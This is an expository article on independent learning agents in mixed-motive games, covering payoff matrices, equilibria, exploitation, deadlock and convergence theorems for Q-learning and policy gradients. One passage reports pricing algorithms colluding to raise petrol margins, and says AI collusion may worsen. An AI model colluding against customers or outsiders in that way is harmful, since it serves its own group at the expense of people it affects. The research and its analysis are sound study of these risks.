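# Cooperation, exploitation and deadlock among independently trained learning agents with partly conflicting goals

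## Zero-sum, fully cooperative and mixed games

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own reward. The agents may be players in a video game, robots in a warehouse, programs that set prices, or self-driving cars at a junction. Their rewards may rise and fall together, or one agent's gain may be exactly another's loss. Most practical cases fall between these extremes. For example, each car at the junction saves time by going first, but both lose badly if they collide.

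Mixed games are the hardest to predict. An independent learner updates its policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment, so its updates take no account of their rewards. Several such learners may still learn to cooperate. They may also all act selfishly and do badly, one may exploit another, or they may never settle on any of several arrangements that would suit them all. Much about the outcome follows from the rewards alone, but it also depends partly on how the agents learn and on whether they learned together or first met after separate training, often by different developers.

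### Reinforcement learning and the Markov game

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A policy may involve chance. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, an opponent can learn to beat any fixed choice, so a good policy picks each option at random with probability one third. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ gives later rewards less weight. Saying that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something means that it raises this sum.

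The Markov decision process, the usual model of a single learner, assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to each possible next state with the same probability. That assumption fails when the environment contains other agents whose behavior is changing. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed using the Markov game instead, a model game theorists already knew as the stochastic game from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman described the paper's contribution as introducing the model to AI and machine learning researchers.

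A Markov game has N agents, a set of states S, and for each agent i an action set A_i and a reward function R_i. At each step all the agents act at once. Their choices form a joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N), and the state s together with the joint action determines both the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ and the reward R_i(s, a) that each agent receives. If π_i stands for the policy of agent i, then agent i tries to maximise

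V_i(π₁, …, π_N) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R_i(s_t, a_t) ],

which depends on everyone's policy. With a single agent the model reduces to a Markov decision process. With a single state it reduces to one small game that the agents repeat, and a single round of that is a matrix game, which a table of payoffs describes completely. In most of the larger simulated worlds each agent also sees only part of the state.

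### Three classes of reward

The classes differ only in their reward functions. In a two-player zero-sum game, r₁ = −r₂ for every state and joint action. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, r₁ = r₂ = … = r_N. A mixed game is neither, so the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call these classes competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive, and credit the taxonomy to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. Littman's paper, a standard reference for the framework, does not contain this threefold division. It defines Markov games for any number of agents but then considers only two agents with opposed goals, a simplification that, as Littman noted, rules out the study of cooperation.

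The third class, mixed games, is also called "mixed-sum" or "mixed-motive". "General-sum" strictly means a game with no restriction on its rewards, which includes zero-sum and fully cooperative games. Many writers nevertheless use it for the mixed class alone, and Du and colleagues treat the two terms as near-synonyms. "Cooperative game theory" is a branch of economics and mathematics about how a group should divide the gains from a joint project, and has no particular connection with fully cooperative games, in which all agents receive the same reward.

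With three or more agents, a game can be zero-sum and still reward some of them for cooperating. Suppose two of three players agree to take something from the third and split it, for rewards of +1, +1 and −2. The rewards sum to zero, but two players have gained by working together. Dafoe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that among three or more players it is mathematically impossible for every pair to have entirely opposed payoffs, so at least one pair will typically have an opportunity to cooperate, if only against a third player. Any two-agent game can also be turned into a three-agent zero-sum game by adding a bystander who takes no actions and receives minus the sum of the other two rewards. The original agents still face the same problem. For predicting behaviour, most zero-sum games with three or more agents therefore belong with the mixed games,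 as do contests between two teams, which are zero-sum between the teams and fully cooperative within each.

### Why the class matters

Two ideas from game theory are enough to state the differences. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy: for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i′, V_i(π_i′, π_−i) ≤ V_i(π_i, π_−i), where π_−i denotes the other agents' policies. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no agent can do better without another doing worse, and these outcomes form the Pareto frontier. Neither property implies the other. For example, every outcome of a two-player zero-sum game is Pareto-optimal, even when the agents play very badly.

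A two-player zero-sum game has a single value v, which is both the most agent 1 can guarantee itself and the least to which agent 2 can hold it. Its equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that if (π₁, π₂) and (π₁′, π₂′) are equilibria, so is (π₁, π₂′). Because each policy belongs to an equilibrium, π₁ secures agent 1 at least v against any opponent, and π₂′ holds agent 1 to at most v. When π₁ is played against π₂′, agent 1 therefore gets exactly v, and neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone. This property is useful for independently trained agents, because a developer who has found one equilibrium policy need not know which equilibrium the opponent's developer found.

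Littman's experiments illustrate the guarantee and what a learner loses by ignoring it. The agents played a small version of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid. Some learned by minimax-Q, which rates each position by what the agent can secure against the worst possible reply, and others by ordinary Q-learning, a method for single agents. After a million training steps, Littman froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The two minimax-Q policies won 35.0 and 37.5 percent of their games against their challengers, less than the 50 percent that perfect play would reach, because learning had not finished. The two Q-learning policies won none, because ordinary Q-learning finds deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. One of these Q-learning policies had won 76.3 percent of its games against a hand-written opponent, so success against one opponent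 was a poor guide to success against another.

In a fully cooperative game, every agent has the same goal. If the agents can act as one decision-maker, the problem is an ordinary single-agent one. Agents that act separately can still fail when several solutions are equally good, because policies from different solutions may be incompatible. For example, it is safe for everyone to drive on the left or for everyone to drive on the right, but not for some to do each. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, demonstrated this with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 that had the same goal. They fine-tuned one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the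 fine-tuning.

Mixed games can also have many equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria may not work together. In addition, the agents may rank the equilibria differently, so an agent has a reason to hold to the one it prefers even when it can see that the other agent is holding to a different one. And there may be no equilibrium that is good for any agent.

### Three small games

Three matrix games show what can go wrong. In each game, two agents each choose between two actions. All three games use the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in different positions. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

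The prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores higher by defecting whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal, since both agents would score 3 if they cooperated. Neither agent has to misjudge the other for this to happen, because even an agent that knew the other would cooperate would gain by defecting, at least in a single round.

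Swapping the two highest payoffs gives the stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to bring down a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both agents prefer the first. They may still fail to reach it because neither is sure the other will hunt stag, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other hunts stag, then stag earns 5p on average and hare earns 3p + (1 − p), so stag is the better choice only when p is above one third. The risk depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Raising the reward for mutual hare-hunting from 1 to 2.5 leaves each agent's ranking of the outcomes unchanged but moves the threshold from one third to five ninths.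 Learners that begin by acting at random hunt stag half the time, so stag would initially be the better choice with the original payoffs and hare would be better with the changed ones.

Swapping the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma instead gives Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
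| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Go straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. If both act on their preferred equilibrium, both go straight and get 0, the worst outcome in the table. Zero-sum games rule out this failure because their equilibria are interchangeable. In Chicken's third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability one third. This treats the drivers alike, but they crash four times in nine and average about 1.67 each, far below the 3 each would get if both swerved. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by going straight.

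All three games are social dilemmas. Each agent is tempted to act selfishly, out of greed or fear of what the other will do, but all lose if all act selfishly. Researchers have since developed sequential social dilemmas, in which agents face the same temptations over long sequences of movement and harvesting in simulated worlds.

### The shared part and the opposed part

The three classes look like separate boxes, but zero-sum and fully cooperative games are better understood as the two ends of a scale. Write A for the first agent's table of payoffs and B for the second's. Then

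A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2 and B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2.

The first term, (A + B)/2, is the same for both agents and by itself would make a fully cooperative game. The second is added to one agent's payoff and subtracted from the other's, so by itself it would make a zero-sum game. Every two-player game is thus the sum of a shared part and an opposed part. The shared part is zero everywhere if r₁ = −r₂, and the opposed part is zero everywhere if r₁ = r₂. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai based a bargaining solution on this split in 2013. The agents agree to do what is best in the shared part, and one then pays the other according to who has the stronger position in the opposed part. This solution needs binding agreements and side payments, which independent learners normally lack.

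The next table gives the split for the three games and for a fourth, known as Deadlock, that uses the same payoffs. In Deadlock, an agent gets 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual defection, 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone. The four numbers in each entry are for both agents cooperating, only the row agent cooperating, only the row agent defecting, and both defecting, in that order. Hunting hare and going straight count as defecting.

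| Game | Shared part | Opposed part (row agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 0, −2.5, 2.5, 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5, 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 0, −1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| Chicken | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 0, −2, 2, 0 |
| Deadlock | 1, 2.5, 2.5, 3 | 0, −2.5, 2.5, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2.5 in the opposed part whatever the other does. In the shared part it loses 0.5 if the other cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects. The gain exceeds the loss by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second, so the agent always does better by defecting. In the stag hunt, an agent that switches to hare while the other hunts stag gains 1.5 in the opposed part but loses 3.5 in the shared part, so neither agent has a reason to switch when both are hunting stag. In Chicken, the pair's total is 6 in every cell except the crash, so the shared part only rewards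 avoiding a crash, and the agents otherwise conflict over who gets the larger share.

One rough way to place a game on the scale is to compare how far each part varies from its lowest to its highest number. The shared part varies by 4 in the stag hunt, 3 in Chicken and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the opposed part varies by 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Of the three, the stag hunt is therefore nearest the cooperative end and the prisoner's dilemma nearest the zero-sum end, which fits their reputations. Deadlock has the same ranges as the prisoner's dilemma, 2 and 5, but it isn't a dilemma, because defecting raises an agent's number in both parts and the agents end at 3, 3, which is Pareto-optimal. The scale measures how much is at stake in each part, but whether a game is a dilemma or harmless depends on whether the same action is better in both parts.

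The split into shared and opposed parts also depends on the units of reward. Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2024) note in *Visualizing 2×2 Normal-Form Games* that affine transformations of the payoffs leave the set of equilibria unchanged. Multiplying one agent's rewards by ten gives neither agent a reason to act differently, yet it changes both the shared and opposed parts. The split is meaningful only if a point of reward to one agent is comparable with a point to the other. This is often a fair assumption for agents from a single laboratory with a single scoring system, but not for agents whose developers each chose their own reward scale.

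Few games are purely competitive or purely cooperative, at least by one way of counting. If two agents each rank the four outcomes of a two-by-two game from worst to best, without ties, each has 24 possible rankings, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games. Marris and colleagues report that 144 games remain if one ignores the labels of the actions, and 78 if one also ignores which agent is which. The agents' rankings are exact opposites in only 24 of the 576 games and identical in another 24. These correspond to 6 and 6 of the 144, leaving 132, or about 92 percent, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The share depends on how the categories are defined. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) cites a taxonomy under which 80.6 percent of two-player games are mixed-motive. Counting abstract games is a poor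 guide to how often each kind occurs in practice, although Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare there too.

Research has not followed these proportions. The best-known successes of multi-agent learning came in two-player zero-sum games such as backgammon, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, partly because the theory for these games is convenient. Dafoe and colleagues used a keyword analysis to estimate that about 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 percent in economics papers and 4 percent in other multi-agent research. The keywords were a rough proxy, but the gap is large. Pant and Yu (2026) found in *Coopetition-Gym v1* that benchmarks still covered mixed games less systematically than zero-sum or fully cooperative ones.

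### Four outcomes

When independent learners meet in a mixed game, four outcomes are worth telling apart.

Cooperation is an outcome in which the agents forgo the selfish action and each does better than if all had acted selfishly, as when both players receive 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. The word describes behaviour and its results, and does not imply that the agents communicated or that any agent's reward includes another's welfare.

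Mutual defection is the outcome in which every agent acts selfishly and all do worse than if they had cooperated.

Exploitation is an outcome in which one agent gains by holding another below what mutual cooperation would give it. The clearest cases are the 5, 0 outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and the 5, 1 outcomes in Chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too, so exploitation lasts only if the victim fails to adapt or has learned something false about its choices. In Chicken, exploitation can last even if the victim adapts, because the driver who swerves is already making its best reply and would fall from 1 to 0 by not swerving.

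Deadlock is a lasting failure to reach any of several mutually beneficial outcomes, because the agents hold out for different ones or expect different ones. It requires a game with at least two such outcomes that the agents rank differently. For example, two friends may both prefer attending a concert together to going alone, but prefer different composers. Games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria of this sort are called bargaining problems. Deadlock in this sense is unrelated to the game named Deadlock, which has a single equilibrium that suits both agents tolerably well.

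Deadlock and mutual defection can look alike because both leave every agent badly off. They differ in how each agent would best respond if it knew the other's policy and could not change it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it would defect whatever the other did. In a deadlock, it would do better to accept the other's preferred agreement than to go without one. A long run of crashes in Chicken meets both definitions, but deadlock is the better name because each driver would gain by swerving if it knew the other would not.

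Hammond and colleagues instead distinguish three kinds of failure, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it, as in the emergency-vehicle experiment. They define conflict more broadly than usual, as any outcome of a mixed game that lies off the Pareto frontier, from warfare to the exhaustion of a fishery. Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group do not want, such as price-fixing between firms that should be competing.

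Mutual defection is conflict in this sense, and so is deadlock. Hammond and colleagues name multiple equilibria as one possible cause of conflict, when several parties make incompatible demands on the same resource. Deadlock also resembles miscoordination, since the agents' policies don't fit together, but the remedies differ. If agents have identical preferences and can communicate, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it, because nobody gains by lying or refusing. If they rank the possible agreements differently, an announcement is also a demand, and an agent may gain by ignoring it.

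Exploitation fits the scheme less well. The outcome 5, 0 in the prisoner's dilemma is Pareto-optimal, so it does not count as conflict, although one agent gets nothing. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, and the definition fits these better because carrying out a threat usually harms both sides. But if an agent gives in permanently without resisting, there may be no inefficiency to detect, and measuring only the distance from the Pareto frontier or only the sum of rewards can miss the exploitation. In Chicken with the payoffs above, the total is 6 whether the drivers share the road fairly or one always yields.

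The same behaviour can be cooperation for the agents involved and collusion for someone outside the group. If the prisoner's dilemma includes the bystander who receives minus the sum of the two agents' rewards, the bystander gets −2 when both agents defect and −6 when both cooperate. Customers are in roughly this position when two sellers keep their prices high. Hammond and colleagues report that the adoption of pricing algorithms, which spread through German petrol retailing from 2017, raised margins by 28 percent in duopoly markets. They expect that as AI systems improve, better communication and better reasoning about others will reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion may get worse because the agents' own objectives conflict with the outcome people want.

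## How independent learners update, and where their updates lead

Most independent learners use Q-learning or the policy gradient, both of which come from work on a single agent in an environment that stays the same. When several learners share an environment, the outcome depends on the class of game and on which parts of their training were independent.

### Three kinds of independent training

Some studies train one network to control every agent, so all the agents share the same parameters. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement. The network receives each agent's identity as an extra input, so that the agents can still behave differently, and it learns from the experience of all of them.

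In other studies, each agent has its own network, and all the agents train together in a single run. They share no weights, but each agent has the same partners throughout training and adapts to their habits.

Agents from different developers are independent in a stronger sense. They train in separate runs and first interact after training. Du and colleagues treat cooperation with unfamiliar agents as a separate research problem. An agent has to reciprocate with like-minded partners, resist exploitation by others, and adapt to conventions it has never seen.

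Results for agents that learn together may not hold for agents paired after training or for copies that share weights. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998), two learners each chose between two actions, and both received a reward of 10 if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. Pairs that learned together soon coordinated, and about half of them settled on each of the two solutions. An agent from one trial, paired with a partner from another, would therefore match it only about half the time, although both had learned well. Copies that share weights must all follow the same policy if they can't tell themselves apart. That helps when the solution is for everyone to do the same thing, but it prevents them from settling on an arrangement in which one agent always yields to the other.

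For this reason the experiments below carry one of three labels: shared weights, trained together, or trained apart.

### Two update rules

A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q_i(s, a_i) of the discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a_i in state s and acts well afterwards. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another in case its estimates are wrong. It then receives a reward r_i, observes the next state s′, and adds to the reward the discounted value of the best action available there. Finally, it moves its old estimate towards this total by a fraction α, the learning rate:

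Q_i(s, a_i) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a_i) + α [ r_i + γ max_u Q_i(s′, u) ].

A matrix game has no next state, so the estimate is a running average that gives recent rewards more weight. With α = 0.1, an old estimate of 2 and a reward of 5, the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3.

The simplest way to explore is to pick a random action with some small probability ε. Boltzmann exploration instead picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ). The temperature τ starts high, which makes the choice nearly random, and falls during training until the agent almost always takes the action it rates best.

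Ignoring the other agents greatly reduces the number of values to estimate. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the example of seven agents with six actions each. Independent learners need a total of 42 estimates per state, whereas a learner that distinguished every joint action would need 6⁷, or 279,936.

A policy-gradient learner adjusts its policy directly. The policy depends on parameters θ_i, such as the weights of a neural network, and each update takes a step of size η in the direction that raises the agent's own expected reward fastest:

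θ_i ← θ_i + η ∂V_i/∂θ_i.

The agent can't calculate V_i, because it doesn't know the others' policies, so it estimates the gradient from play. It runs an episode, adds up its rewards to get R_i, and uses

R_i Σ_k ∂ log π_i(a_k | s_k)/∂θ_i,

where the sum runs over the actions it took. Each term points in the direction that would make that action more likely, so actions from high-reward episodes gain probability at the expense of the rest. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, show that this estimate is right on average, and that a little random exploration keeps its variance bounded. Two refinements appear in many experiments. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a second network to predict rewards, which serve as a baseline for judging each action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also limits how far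 an update can change the policy.

Neither rule contains anyone else's reward or parameters.

### A moving target

For a single agent, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof assumes that the environment does not change. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment includes the others, so it changes whenever they update, which researchers call non-stationarity.

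In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the partner cooperates 90 percent of the time. Defecting then earns 4.6 on average, and a Q-learner will eventually estimate its value at about 4.6. If the partner's own learning lowers its cooperation to 10 percent, defecting earns only 1.4 on average, so an estimate that was correct when the agent formed it is now too high. A naive learner treats such changes as part of its environment and does not account for its own part in causing them.

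Exploration adds noise. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, at least one agent explores in about 65 percent of rounds, and a learner that reacts quickly may change its policy in response to actions that were only exploratory.

Training on stored experience makes learning harder when an agent's partners are also learning. Q-learning with neural networks usually trains on a replay buffer, a memory of past moves and rewards, and much of that memory records how the partners used to behave. Papoudakis and colleagues blame this for the weakness of independent Q-learning in tasks that need close coordination. Independent A2C and PPO, which discard old experience, did better in most of those tasks.

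Non-stationarity is not always harmful. Du and colleagues describe an argument that a growing population can push learners out of mediocre strategies they would otherwise have little reason to leave. A stable environment would not guarantee good outcomes either. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) names equilibrium selection as the other main difficulty, since a game may have many equilibria and learners often reach a poor one.

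### One worked example from each class

In a game with two actions per agent, a policy without memory is just the probability of choosing the first action. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013; first presented in 2000) analyzes two agents that train together in such games by following exact gradients. Each agent's gradient is the expected payoff of its first action minus the expected payoff of its second.

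**Matching pennies** is a zero-sum game in which each agent shows heads or tails. The first agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The first agent shows heads with probability p, and the second with probability q. The first agent's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so its gradient is 4q − 2, and the second agent's gradient is 2 − 4p. The only equilibrium is p = q = ½.

Suppose they start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5. The second agent gains by showing tails more often, so q falls below one half. The first agent then also gains by showing tails, so p falls. When p drops below one half, the second agent turns back towards heads, and the first later does the same. If x = p − 0.5 and y = q − 0.5, then with infinitely small steps x changes at rate 4y and y at rate −4x. This keeps x² + y² constant, so the agents circle the equilibrium at a radius of 0.3. With simultaneous steps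 of size η, each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 16η², and the agents spiral slowly outwards until p or q reaches 0 or 1.

**The prisoner's dilemma** has no circles. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), so the gradient on an agent's own probability of cooperating is

3q − (1 + 4q) = −(1 + q).

The gradient of an agent's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is negative for every q, the partner's probability of cooperating, and most negative when the partner always cooperates. Two agents that start at one half and take gradient steps of size 0.1 move to 0.35, then 0.215, then about 0.09, and reach zero on the fourth step. Their expected payoffs fall from 2.25 to 1. Each agent's step would raise its own payoff if the partner's policy stayed fixed, but both policies change. At the starting point, an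 agent gains 1.5 for each unit by which it lowers its own probability of cooperating and loses 3.5 for each unit by which the partner lowers its own. A Q-learner whose estimates keep up with the partner also learns to defect, because its estimated value for defecting is 1 + q higher than for cooperating. This outcome is certain only for policies without memory. Q-learners that remember earlier rounds sometimes keep cooperating.

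Sharing weights does not change this result if training credits each copy's actions only with that copy's reward, because each copy then contributes −(1 + p) to the update. But if a programmer writes one copy's reward as a function of the shared probability, 1 + 3p − p², and follows its gradient, the copies climb to full cooperation, because the gradient, 3 − 2p, is always positive. This gradient includes the effect of the partner's simultaneous change, which independent learners leave out. Two programs that both train a network against itself can therefore reach different outcomes in the same game, one full defection and the other full cooperation.

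**The climbing game** of Claus and Boutilier is fully cooperative, so both agents receive the number in the cell.

| | B: top | B: middle | B: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: top | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A: middle | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A: safe | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11. But both agents explore early in training, and against a partner that picks at random, A averages −6.33 from top, −7.67 from middle and 3.67 from safe, while B averages −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both therefore rate the safe action highest, and as each plays it more often, the other has fewer chances to learn what top is worth.

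In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, two agents trained together, A and B, first settled on the safe pair of actions, which scored 5. While A kept playing safe, B found that middle scored 6 and switched. A then found that middle scored 7 against B's new choice and switched too. They stayed there because an agent that tries top alone scores −30. To reach 11, both would have to switch to top at the same time. Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation, in which a learner judges an action by how well it does against all the partner's moves, including ones that a competent partner would avoid.

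Later experiments with the climbing game mostly agree. In experiments by Papoudakis and colleagues, independent A2C and PPO learners with shared weights earned exactly 7 a round in every run. Independent Q-learners averaged 7.8 with wide variation, so some runs must have found the best pair. In experiments by Matignon and colleagues, Q-learners trained together found the best pair in 16 percent of trials. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), policy-gradient learners never got past the safe pair. The game is still a standard test, for instance in *QSIM* (2026).

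The same arithmetic predicts success as well as failure. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game pays 10 for either of two risky combinations, a penalty k if the agents choose risky actions from different combinations, 2 if both take a safe action, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, a risky action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe one 2/3, so the risky actions look better only if k is above −8. All nine algorithms that Papoudakis and colleagues tested with shared weights earned essentially the full 10 a round at k = 0 and 2 a round at k = −25 and below. But after carefully tuning how exploration declined, Matignon and colleagues got Q-learners trained together to the best outcome in 97 percent of trials even at k = −100. They add that changing one setting could turn success into failure.

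One remedy is optimism, which means giving little or no weight to low rewards on the assumption that the partner was exploring. With it, Matignon and colleagues raised success in the climbing game from 16 to 100 percent, and *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports the full 11 a round for a policy-gradient method. The method that ignored low rewards entirely fell to 7 percent when some rewards were random, because a lucky high reward could make a poor action look good. Optimism also depends on the partner having the same goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, an optimistic learner would rate defection at 5, the reward for defecting when the partner cooperates, but the partner does better by defecting too.

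### What theorists have proved

Many of the theorems rest on the idea of regret. Take the moves the other agents actually made over T rounds, and find the single action that would have earned the most if the agent had played it every time. Regret is the average amount by which the agent fell short of that:

Regret_i = (1/T) [ max_a Σ_t r_i(a, a_−i,t) − Σ_t r_i(a_i,t, a_−i,t) ].

A no-regret algorithm brings an agent's average regret per round to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other agents do. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several, including exponential weights, which gives an action a higher probability the larger its total payoff would have been so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected average regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n), provided the agent learns after each round what payoff every action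 would have given.

An algorithm that always plays the action that has done best so far does not guarantee low regret. Its regret can be about one half on payoffs between 0 and 1, because an adversary can predict its choices. Hartline notes that this algorithm is related to Q-learning without states, so the guarantees below do not automatically cover Q-learners.

**In two-player zero-sum games, average policies converge.** Suppose both agents have regret of at most ε. Let v be the value of the game, g the first agent's average payoff, and x̄ and ȳ the two agents' average policies. The best reply to ȳ earns at least v, so g is at least v − ε. The second agent's regret is also at most ε, so no reply to x̄ could have held the first agent below g − ε. Therefore x̄ guarantees the first agent at least v − 2ε. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) gives the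 general version, with the same factor of two. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, credit the underlying result to Freund and Schapire (1999).

The policies themselves need not converge. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that for a broad family of no-regret learners in zero-sum games, policies started from almost any point return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. The circles in matching pennies are a simple case. This matters in practice because developers normally keep the last policy, not the average. An agent stopped at p = 0.9 in matching pennies would lose 0.8 a round to an opponent that always showed tails, even though its average policy was the equilibrium one. Other algorithms, such as the extra-gradient method,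 do converge to an equilibrium in these games.

**In potential games, independent policy gradient reaches some equilibrium.** A potential game has a single function Φ such that when one agent alone changes its policy, that agent's expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. The simplest example is a fully cooperative game, where Φ is the common reward. Each agent's gradient on its own reward is also the gradient of Φ with respect to that agent's parameters, so when all the agents update at once, they take one uphill step on Φ. If the steps are small enough, Φ keeps rising, so the agents can't cycle.

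Leonardos and colleagues extended this to Markov games. They proved that agents trained together come within ε of a Nash equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to at most 1/ε² with exact gradients, or 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from play. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) improved the exact-gradient bound to 1/ε for a variant called natural policy gradient, under some further assumptions. It can be hard to tell whether a Markov game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues constructed games that have none even though every state on its own is a potential game, and others that have one even though some states are purely competitive.

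Q-learners have a comparable guarantee in fully cooperative matrix games. Claus and Boutilier showed that they almost surely reach an equilibrium if exploration gradually dies out, but warned that the declining exploration can make each move to a better outcome very slow. Anagnostides and colleagues found an extreme case of slowness in regret matching, an algorithm that plays each action in proportion to the accumulated regret for not having played it. In some fully cooperative two-player games, it takes exponentially many rounds to get even roughly near a Nash equilibrium, because the only action that would improve the outcome accumulates negative regret, and the agent ignores that action until its total rises above zero again. The variant regret matching+ avoids this by resetting negative totals to zero after every round, and it reaches an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds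 at most proportional to 1/ε⁴.

**In general-sum games, no-regret learning guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.** This is a probability distribution σ over joint actions for which no agent would do better, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others followed σ:

E_σ[ r_i(a) ] ≥ E_σ[ r_i(a_i′, a_−i) ] for every agent i and every action a_i′.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) suggests imagining a coordinator who draws a joint action from σ and tells each agent its part. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, but so do distributions in which the agents' choices depend on each other. In Chicken, for example, a traffic light could send one driver straight and tell the other to swerve, with each driver going straight half the time. Each driver averages 3 by obeying, compared with 2.5 by always going straight and 2 by always swerving.

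If every agent's regret is at most ε, the record of what they played is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε, even without a coordinator. This follows directly from the definitions. But low regret is a weak condition, because it only compares an agent's play with repeating a single action throughout. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) notes that a coarse correlated equilibrium may include strictly dominated actions, which earn less than some alternative whatever the others do.

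In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, the test allows only mutual defection. In each round that an agent cooperates, its payoff is at least 1 lower than if it had defected, so the share of rounds it cooperates in can't exceed its regret. By Hartline's bound, an agent using exponential weights will on average cooperate in at most about 8 percent of 10,000 rounds, and in a smaller share as play continues.

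A coarse correlated equilibrium describes the average of play, and play itself may keep changing forever. For two agents with two actions each, Singh and colleagues proved that gradient learners either converge to a Nash equilibrium or cycle with average payoffs that match those of a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee does not extend to larger games. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) review results in which no-regret learners cycle or behave chaotically even while their averages converge. They also proved that in some games, including a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no deterministic, memoryless learning rule leads to the Nash equilibria from every starting point.

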